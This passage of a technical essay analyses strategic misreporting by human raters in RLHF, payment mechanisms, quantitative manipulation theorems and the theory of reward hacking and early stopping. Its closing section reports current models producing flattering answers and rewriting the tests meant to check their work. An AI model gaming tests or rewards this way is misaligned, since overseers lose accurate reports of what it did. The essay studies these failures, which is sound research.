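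Standard RLHF pools all comparisons without recording who made them. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a reward model built this way behaves like the Borda count. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) adds that this can give raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the four voters in the first Borda example compared every pair of alternatives without noise, A and B would each win six comparisons. The fourth voter could put B ahead by falsely choosing C over A.

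Wojtowicz and colleagues conclude that pooled RLHF is strategy-proof when raters' choices contain no noise, which seems to contradict the result above. The results differ because their model chooses between two answers at random, with probabilities that match the raters' choices overall. The fourth voter's lie would then leave B winning as often as before, but C would win more often and A less often, which she would not want. If the model instead always gives the top-scoring answer, a small change in the scores can switch the result to B.

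Noise gives raters a reason to lie even when the model chooses at random. A rater with a slight preference might honestly pick her preferred answer 60% of the time, but she could move the model further by picking it every time.

### Demonstrations with consequences

In 2020, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* applied Gibbard's theorem on procedures that involve chance to AI training. In the paper's setup, a robot watches several people's demonstrations and then tries to maximise their total reward, so at least one person's best demonstration will usually depend on what the others do.

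The best misleading demonstration can be easy to find. Suppose two gardeners show a robot how many of ten beds to plant with tomatoes, and the robot copies their average. The first demonstrates 2, and the second wants 6. If the second honestly demonstrates 6, the robot plants 4 beds, but if she demonstrates 10, it plants the 6 she wants. The paper proves that a person can compute the best misleading demonstration quickly for a widely used family of learning methods.

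Its remedy is to learn from actions that matter to the people who take them. A gardener who has to eat what she plants may not want ten beds of tomatoes. The paper gives each person a payoff of

β × (her reward from her own demonstration) + (her reward from what the robot does),

where β measures how much the demonstration matters to her. In a task with one step and whole-number rewards from 0 to M, a demonstration she does not like best costs her at least β. The robot's response can be worth at most M, so if β is greater than M, she does best to demonstrate something she really does like best.

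This is a demanding condition, but smaller values of β also help. Suppose three people vote for one of three alternatives, with ties broken at random, and one of them values A, B and C at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. If the other two vote for B and C, an honest vote for A leads to a three-way tie worth ⅓ to her on average, while a vote for B gets her 0.4. If she also receives the alternative she votes for, with β = 1, voting for A gets her 0.83 and voting for B gets her 0.8. Among all possible sets of values that add up to 1, the share for which a voter's best vote depends on the other votes falls from a third to a ninth.

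The paper cites Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016 and was making racist remarks within a day. It argues that this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where offensive messages have consequences. RLHF offers little of this protection, since a rater is not usually affected by the answer she picks in a comparison.

### Paying for honest reports

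Payments are another way to make lying costly. In *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) consider groups, such as departments of a company, that share one language model. Each group reports its size and a reward function. Training maximises the total value to the groups minus a penalty for moving away from the initial model. A group can nearly always gain by understating its reward for its least favourite answer.

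Suppose two equally large groups share a model that initially gives each of two answers half the time. The first group values the answers at 1 and 0.5, and the second at 0.5 and 1. The table shows what happens if the first group reports 0 instead of 0.5 for the second answer, using a KL penalty with a weight of 1.

| | Honest | Dishonest |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the first answer | 50% | 62% |
| Value to the first group | 0.75 | 0.81 |
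| Payment | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Value minus payment | 0.72 | 0.69 |

The payment comes from a version of the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism that counts the training penalty as part of the total. It makes honesty optimal for every group, whatever the others report. If noise changes the reported rewards by at most ε, a group of size w can gain no more than 2wε by lying.

Working out the payments takes one extra training run for each group, to find the model the other groups would have had without it. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. Developers can compare the final model with versions saved during training, which requires no extra runs but weakens the guarantee. Or they can stop the extra runs early, which preserves the incentive to be honest but may produce negative payments. In experiments with the language model Llama-2 7B, one group could get a model it valued more by overstating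 its size or exaggerating its preferences, and the payments removed the gain. The experiments covered only these two kinds of lie and a limited set of blended models.

These payments suit customers who share a model. Hired raters expect to be paid, and they may be careless as well as dishonest, so Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan model effort and truthfulness together in *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points to older schemes, such as the Bayesian truth serum, that use payments to encourage honest opinions when nobody can check the answers.

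When somebody can check the answers later, a platform can reward accuracy with influence instead of money. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, study questions that sensors can eventually settle, such as whether a road is congested. Their method gives more weight to workers whose reports prove accurate, and they prove that this makes honesty optimal. Compared with following the best worker throughout, the method's total extra error grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average per round shrinks towards zero. Under the median rule, that average need not shrink, because the median never gives the best worker full control. The method does not extend to matters of taste, where no later fact shows who was right.

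### Honest raters and perfect records

In the earlier examples, lying and hacking could each occur without the other, but the two cases came from different procedures. RLHF makes it possible to test within a single system whether the two theorems describe the same limit. If they do, solving either lying or hacking should also solve the other.

Even if all raters are honest, the learned reward is almost certain to be hackable. Suppose a single rater's rewards for three answers are 2, 1 and 0. In 1,000 comparisons of each pair, she should choose the first answer over the second about 731 times, and the second over the third equally often. Ordinary sampling error could change these counts to 711 and 750. If her other comparisons come out as expected, the learned rewards are then 2, 1.1 and 0. This is the earlier example of a hackable proxy that ranks every action correctly.

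More comparisons would reduce this error, but other errors can remain. A reward model that lacks a feature, as the cleaning robot's proxy lacked the kitchen, cannot learn that feature's weight. Pooling choices can also hide how strongly people feel. If two honest raters each prefer answer A by 1, a third prefers answer B by 5, and all three always pick the answer they prefer, the pooled comparisons favour A although B is better in total.

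Suppose the learned reward captures the reports exactly, as in the first table. There was no hacking relative to the reports in that example, but Rater 1 still gained by pretending to dislike humour.

The median method shows the reverse is also possible. With exact estimates and a box of possible features, no rater can gain by lying. But if three raters put weights of −1, −1 and 5 on humour, the median is −1, so the learned reward favours less humour, while the raters' total is 3, which favours more. The learned reward therefore ranks policies in the opposite order to their total, even though every rater reported honestly.

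These results favour the two-limits view, since a developer can solve either problem and still have the other. Sampling error gives the one-limit view some support, because it both makes learned rewards hackable and gives raters a reason to exaggerate under the median method. But unlimited data would remove sampling error, and Rater 1 would still have the same reason to lie.

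## The view that both theorems demand too much

Both theorems use pass-or-fail tests. A single profitable lie disqualifies a voting rule, and a single reversed pair of policies disqualifies a proxy, regardless of how often such failures occur or how much anyone loses by them. On the third view, this makes both theorems too demanding. They show that perfect guarantees are almost never available, but most people would settle for failures that are rare or small.

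Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is "arguably too strict" and say the main problem is its symmetry. If a robot that is learning to wash dishes solved climate change instead, it would earn a low proxy return and a very high true return. That possibility makes the dishwashing reward hackable, even though the robot is very unlikely to learn to do this. Skalse and colleagues worry more about simple behaviours with a low proxy return and a high true return. A robot might learn these early in training, which would lead the designer to trust the proxy, and then abandon them as training continued.

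They suggest two milder definitions. One would count a reversed pair only if the two policies differ in true return by more than some tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.01, the cleaning robot's proxy [1, 1, 0.99] would pass and [1, 1, 0] would fail. The other would count how many pairs of policies the proxy puts in the wrong order, which requires assumptions about the policies that training is likely to produce. Social choice theorists have done similar work on voting rules.

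### How often a lie pays

Changing the winner at one of the 1,296 possible sets of ballots makes a dictatorship over four voters and three alternatives fail the test, but profitable lies remain rare. Suppose the dictator submits A, B, C at the altered set, and B now wins instead of A. She can get A back by submitting A, C, B. Each of the other voters can produce the altered set only from sets that differ from it in her ballot alone, and she gains by doing so only if she prefers B to A. At most three of her rankings meet both conditions, so some voter can gain by lying at no more than 1 + 3 × 3 = 10 sets of ballots. With 20 voters, the limit is 58 sets out of about 3.7 quadrillion.

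The Borda count fails the same test far more often. With two voters, three alternatives and alphabetical tie-breaking, checking all 36 sets of ballots shows that a voter can gain by lying in 14 of them. If we pick a set of ballots, a voter and a false ballot at random, the probability that the voter benefits from the lie is 7/180, or about 4%.

The altered dictatorship rarely rewards lying, but it is of no use to anyone who objects to dictators. The third view needs a rule that is far from any dictatorship and still almost never rewards a lie. Several theorems limit how rare profitable lies can be under such a rule. Let d be the smallest share of the sets of ballots at which we would have to change the winner to turn the rule into a dictatorship, and let n be the number of voters. Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues (2011), in *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite Theorem for Three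 Alternatives*, considered elections in which every ranking is equally likely. Suppose a random voter replaces her ballot with a random one. If the rule treats the three alternatives alike, the switch benefits her with a probability of at least

C × d² / n,

where C is a fixed positive constant. They also proved a version for rules that favour some alternatives.

Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel (2012), in *The Geometry of Manipulation*, covered four or more alternatives, again for rules that treat them alike. With m alternatives, the probability that a random set of ballots gives somebody a profitable lie is at least

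d² / (10⁴ × n³ × m³⁰).

Assuming that a rule treats all alternatives equally is restrictive, because it excludes rules that break ties alphabetically. Mossel and Rácz (2015) removed this assumption in *A Quantitative Gibbard–Satterthwaite Theorem without Neutrality*. They showed that if a rule is far from every strategy-proof rule, a random preference profile is manipulable with probability at least one divided by a polynomial in the number of voters, the number of alternatives and the inverse of that distance.

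These limits are far too low to describe a real election. With 100 voters, four alternatives and d = ½, the formula from *The Geometry of Manipulation* guarantees a probability of only about 2 in 10²⁹. Theorists care more about how fast the limit falls as voters are added. Under the altered dictatorship, each extra voter divides the share of sets with profitable lies by nearly 6. The share cannot keep falling that fast under any rule that stays well away from the strategy-proof ones, because the limit falls only polynomially, which is slower than any such exponential.

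Yet lies that benefit the voter can become rare enough to satisfy most voters. Suppose a million people use the Borda count on three alternatives and every ranking is equally likely. The gap between two alternatives' scores is typically about 1,400 points, but one voter's lie can change it by at most one point. As a result, some voter could gain by lying alone in only about one election in 1,200. This figure assumes that voters act alone and that ballots are random. A thousand like-minded voters who falsely rank the same rival last can move the gap by up to 1,000 points, which could easily decide a close race.

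### Hiding profitable lies behind hard calculations

Even if profitable lies exist, they might be too hard to find. *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election* (Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick, 1989) describes a voting rule under which anyone can work out the winner quickly, but finding a ballot that would elect a chosen candidate is NP-hard, even for a voter who knows all the other ballots. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem in a reasonable time as the cases get larger.

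Some rules lack this protection. Under the Borda count, the voter can put her candidate first and then fill the remaining places one at a time, each time choosing an alternative that still lets her candidate win. This procedure finds a ballot that makes her candidate win whenever one exists.

Even under the harder rule, NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, so most voters in most elections could still find a good lie at once. A voter could draw a false ballot at random, work out who would win, and try again if the result is no better. The theorems about random ballots imply that such guesses succeed often enough to make some opportunities easy to find. With three alternatives this adds little, because a voter has only five false ballots to try. Hard cases arise when there are many alternatives, so it matters that the later theorems allow any number and that their bounds shrink only polynomially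 as alternatives are added.

These results do not rule out all protection. Real ballots are not uniformly random, voters seldom know how others will vote, and the proven success rates are tiny. A rule could still make the great majority of profitable lies hard to find. But a designer who wanted to rely on this would have to show that it holds in typical elections, which NP-hardness does not establish.

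### A tolerance for small errors in the reward

For rewards, a mild guarantee is easy to derive. Suppose the true reward and the proxy never differ by more than η for any action in any state. Over a whole run, the difference adds up to at most

η + γη + γ²η + … = η / (1 − γ),

so the two returns of any policy differ by no more than this.

Now suppose the true reward ranks π above π′ and the proxy ranks them the other way round. The true lead of π plus the proxy lead of π′ is

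[J₁(π) − J₁(π′)] + [J₂(π′) − J₂(π)] = [J₁(π) − J₂(π)] + [J₂(π′) − J₁(π′)],

and each bracket on the right is at most η/(1 − γ). The two leads therefore add up to at most 2η/(1 − γ), and they cannot both exceed η/(1 − γ).

With η = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, that limit is 1. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, returns can be as high as 100, so when the true reward and the proxy rank two policies in opposite orders, at least one of the two differences in return is no more than 1% of the scale. Switching to a policy with a higher proxy return lowers the true return by less than 2, if at all. The proxy is almost certainly hackable, but many designers would be happy with it.

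The condition is harder to meet than it looks, because it applies to every action in every state, however unusual. Suppose a language model can give 1,000 answers to a question. A reward model scores 999 of them correctly, all between 0 and 0.9, but gives the last one a score of 1 when its true value is 0. The average error is only 0.001, yet training that maximises the score still leads the language model to give the worthless answer every time. A small average error is little protection when training searches for the exceptions, so the tolerance helps only a designer who can bound the largest error.

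### Safe horizons for learned world models

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a similar guarantee for agents that plan with a learned model of their environment. It counts a reversal only if both leads exceed a tolerance ε. Let δ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and reality assign to any set of next states, for any state and action. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no such reversal occurs as long as the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is at most

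H = ½ × [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

For ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, the square root is 20 and H is 11, which corresponds to a discount factor of about 0.91. A simpler, more cautious rule is to keep the horizon below √(ε/δ), which is 10 here.

We can also solve the formula for ε to find the largest reversal that a given error allows. The table compares this with the limit for an error in the reward.

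| Effective horizon | Reward wrong by up to 0.01 | World model wrong by up to 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 steps | 0.11 | 1 |
| 100 steps | 1 | About 50 |

Errors in the reward add up step by step, but errors in the model compound, because one wrong prediction can place the agent in a different state for the rest of the run. At a horizon of 100 steps, a model error of 1% can produce a reversal worth half of the highest possible return. The formula is exact for the worst case, and many models with the same error will do better. To guarantee reversals below 1 at that horizon, δ would have to be about 0.0001.

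### Proxies that correlate with the goal

Designers can seldom bound the largest error, but they may be able to check how well a proxy tracks the true reward under ordinary behaviour. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2025) based their definition of reward hacking on this idea in *Correlated Proxies*. They start from a reference policy under which the proxy and the true reward are positively correlated. Hacking occurs if optimising the proxy produces a policy with a lower true return than the reference policy. Unlike hackability, hacking in this sense depends on which policy training produces.

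Staying close to a reference policy does not make a proxy unhackable, but it does limit the damage. The relevant measure of distance is the chi-squared divergence, χ², between the two policies' visit counts, rescaled so that they add up to 1. It is the sum of (new share − old share)² / old share over all states and actions. If σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards under the reference policy, then with gains measured per step,

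true gain / σ₁ ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain / σ₂ − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

This is because we can split the proxy into a part proportional to the true reward and a remainder uncorrelated with it. A policy can gain more from the remainder only by moving away from the reference policy, and the χ² divergence between the two policies limits that gain.

If the cleaning robot's reference policy cleans each room half the time, and each plan is treated as a single action, the proxy [1, 1, 0] has a correlation of 0.82 with the true reward. The table shows the formula applied to two changes that score equally well on the proxy.

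| Chance of cleaning attic, bedroom, kitchen | Proxy gain | Lowest true gain the formula allows | Actual true gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51%, 51%, 50% | 0.02 | 0.013 | 0.02 |
| 51%, 51%, 46% | 0.02 | −0.022 | −0.02 |

A designer who penalises χ² favours the first change, because the second moves further from the reference policy for the same proxy gain. Laidlaw and colleagues tested this kind of penalty in four realistic settings, including RLHF, and found that it prevented hacking better than the usual KL penalty on action probabilities.

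The correlation describes the reference policy's behaviour, and the method's guarantee weakens as the agent moves away from that policy. Large improvements usually require large changes in behaviour, so the guarantee is weakest where a designer has the most to gain.

### Stopping before the true return falls

Karwowski and colleagues measured how often optimising a proxy backfires. They generated small artificial environments, including grids, trees and random networks of up to 512 states. In each one they drew two random reward functions, treated one as the true reward, and made ten proxies by blending it with the other in different proportions. They optimised each proxy more and more strongly and recorded the true return as they did so.

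In 19.3% of the experiments, the true return ended below an earlier peak. The hacking theorem implies that nearly all the proxies in the study were hackable, since a random blend almost never ranks policies exactly as the true reward does. Most of the hackable proxies therefore caused no such drop. The percentage depends on how the researchers drew the environments and rewards, so it does not transfer to real systems. Skalse and colleagues report that when Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt wrote plausible but flawed proxies by hand, five of nine settings led to hacking.

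The drop in true return comes late because the possible visit counts form a solid with flat faces. An agent that starts inside this solid can at first move straight along the proxy's arrow. If the angle θ between that arrow and the true reward's is less than 90°, the true return rises too. When the agent reaches a face, it has to turn and slide along the face, and each turn takes it further from the proxy's arrow. Once it has turned by more than 90° − θ, it may be moving against the true reward.

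This suggests a stopping rule. After a turn of φ degrees, each unit of distance yields cos φ times as much proxy return as it did at the start, and training should stop when cos φ falls below sin θ. For example, if the designer believes that the proxy is within 30° of the true reward, training should stop when proxy return per unit of distance falls below half its initial rate.

The rule prevented every drop in the experiments, but stopping early gave up an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the size and type of environment. This happens because the rule guards against every true reward within the angle θ of the proxy, and most of these would have kept rising. The rule offers no protection if the designer overestimates how close the proxy is to the true reward. Drops were less severe for short-sighted agents, which fits the finding that model errors matter less at short horizons.

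### When an omission does harm

The results so far suggest that hacking is often small or avoidable, but several other papers argue that serious harm follows from the structure of proxy optimisation. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, consider a proxy that leaves out some of the features people care about. Every feature takes resources, and resources are limited. If the agent maximises the proxy, every omitted feature falls to its lowest possible value, because any resources still used on it could have gone towards a feature that the proxy counts.

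Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, illustrates this with two features, such as happiness (x) and beauty (y). The true value is x + y, neither feature can be negative, and resources allow any combination with

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20.

The best combination is about 3.32 of each, with a true value of 6.64. The proxy counts only happiness. The table shows one path an optimiser could take, starting from 3 of each.

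| | Happiness | Beauty | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Resources run out | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| Beauty starts to suffer | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

At first the true value rises with the proxy. Gaining the last quarter-point of happiness then means losing two points of beauty. An optimiser that stopped at 4 would reach 94% of the highest possible proxy value, and the true value would be no lower than at the start.

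Driving omitted features to their minimum is not always harmful, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add a condition. Roughly, if feasible states extend indefinitely in some direction, their true value must eventually fall below any given level in that direction. Under this condition, optimisation can push the true value below any chosen level if some omitted feature can fall far enough.

Neth objects first that the result relies heavily on the proviso, since it shows only what would happen if features could fall very low. If the example starts at 2 and 2, with a true value of 4, the optimiser still ends at 4.25, a slight improvement. Neth also objects that the condition excludes every true utility function with a limit to how bad things can get. Replacing x + y with an S-shaped function of x + y that stays between 0 and 1 violates the condition, but the proxy leads to the same poor result.

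He proposes two conditions instead. The weaker one requires that every best state keeps some omitted feature above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then falls short of the best state, by 2.4 points in the example. The stronger one requires that some omitted feature is currently above its minimum and that every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the current state. This holds at the starting point of 3 and 3, where the optimiser loses 1.75 points, but not at 2 and 2.

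Neth's stronger condition gives a reason to expect real losses, which hackability alone does not. It is also plausible wherever a proxy omits something important that people already have a fair amount of. But the result describes only the limit of optimisation. Neth acknowledges that it gives no rate, and one remedy he considers is stopping when things start getting worse. This requires less knowledge than Karwowski and colleagues' rule, since someone only has to notice the decline, but it also requires a system that people can still switch off.

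### Whether finite evaluation makes hacking inevitable

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* makes the stronger claim that hacking follows from axioms no alignment researcher should deny. Its main result uses four axioms: the quality of an output has at least two dimensions, the evaluation produces fewer numbers than there are dimensions, training influences the agent, and the agent's effort is limited. The paper concludes that the agent will put too little effort into whatever the evaluation doesn't measure.

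In the paper's model, the agent cares partly about the evaluation and partly about the true goal. Suppose it weights the two equally and divides one unit of effort between accuracy and clarity. These qualities matter equally, and each equals the square root of the effort spent on it.

| Evaluation | Effort on accuracy, clarity | Total quality |
|---|---|---|
| Measures accuracy only | 80%, 20% | 1.34 |
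| Gives one score for the sum of both | 50%, 50% | 1.41 |

The second evaluation satisfies all four axioms, since one score is fewer than two dimensions, but it causes no distortion. The conclusion therefore needs a further assumption, introduced with the model, that the evaluation measures some qualities separately and ignores the rest. The paper does discuss evaluators that give a single overall score, and objects that one number controls only one direction in the space of qualities. But one direction is enough if true value rises in that direction. An evaluation causes distortion when it weights qualities wrongly, however many scores it reports. The hacking theorem supports the same conclusion, because an equivalent proxy also assigns just one number to each action.

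Even when the evaluation leaves out clarity, the loss in this example is only 5%. The loss grows if the agent cares less about the true goal, reaching 23% when the evaluation gets nine tenths of the weight. The axioms do not specify this weight, so they do not determine how serious hacking will be.

A second result concerns agents that use many tools. Each pair of tools can interact, so the number of qualities to check grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. Evaluation budgets are unlikely to keep up, so the share of qualities measured falls towards zero. This is reasonable, but the paper's conclusion that hacking grows more severe without bound does not follow. Suppose there are 100 equally important qualities and the evaluation measures just one. With the same even weighting as before, the agent spends about 4% of its effort on that quality instead of the ideal 1%, and total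 quality falls by only 0.5%. An evaluation that covers a tiny share of the qualities causes little distortion, as long as the agent still gives some weight to the true goal.

### How much a designer would have to specify

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, address the size of the harm. They study rewards that depend only on outcomes and call performance catastrophic when it falls below a safety threshold that could be met by behaviour chosen without knowing anything about the environment or the goal. On their account, the danger comes from competence, since a robot with random controls falls over and does little damage, while a highly capable robot that pursues the wrong goal could rearrange the world.

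They prove that a safe proxy must contain a minimum amount of information about the true reward. Measured in bits, it is at least

(1/p) × D(V, b).

Here p is the highest probability with which a capable agent can bring about any particular outcome, averaged over environments. V is the safety threshold, and b is a benchmark, close to zero, for an agent that optimises an unrelated reward. D is the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability V and one that lands heads with probability b.

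If p is one in a million, V is 0.5 and b is 0.01, the formula gives a requirement of about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes, which is smaller than many photographs. Marklund and colleagues expect far larger numbers, because describing one outcome of a coding agent's work could take terabytes and a proxy would have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. But rarity enters the formula only through its logarithm. With the same threshold, D would reach a terabyte only if b were around one in 2 to the power of 16 trillion.

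The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning the reward of one outcome reveals nothing about the reward of any other. Reward models, however, depend on generalising from some outcomes to others. A second theorem allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes but none between groups, and Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement would still be prohibitive. They leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to future work.

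Their last theorem, which they call Goldilocks' Law, supports a more moderate position. Under mild conditions, however little information the designer can supply, some proxy improves on uninformed behaviour if the agent optimises it only gently. This agrees with the experiments on early stopping, where moderate optimisation of a flawed proxy usually helped.

The remaining disagreement is about whether anyone can tell when to stop optimising. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that developers cannot locate the breaking point in advance. Imperfect objectives and imperfect training both create gaps between what developers intend and what a system does. Maier and colleagues consider it plausible that these gaps lead to failure by default under strong optimisation, and they conclude that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimisation. The stopping rule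 of Karwowski and colleagues locates a safe point, but only if the designer can bound the angle between the proxy and the true reward. For a narrow task, designers might estimate that angle from expert judgements of a sample of behaviour. It is much less clear what such a sample would have to contain for a system that does almost anything.

### Cheating by current models

Skalse and colleagues wrote in 2022 that reward hacking had usually been avoidable in practice, with some care. Evidence from newer systems is less reassuring. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) survey cases ranging from padded or flattering answers to agents that rewrite the tests meant to check their work. They hypothesize that hacking arises because training compresses complex human aims into simple scores, so a valid proof and a fabricated one can earn the same reward. Because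 the survey is a collection of cases, it does not show how common hacking is.

The third view relies partly on such failures being rare, so it would be much weaker if they proved common in ordinary use. They are also real reversals, because an agent that rewrites its tests can score well without doing the work.

This weakens the third view's claim that hacking is rare. A reversed pair in the theorem may involve a policy that no training process would produce, whereas here a model in actual use reached high scores without doing the work. The view's other claim, that failures are often small, is harder to test with these figures. They record cheating on test tasks, where the main harm is a misleading estimate of ability, and the same behaviour could do far more or far less harm in ordinary use.
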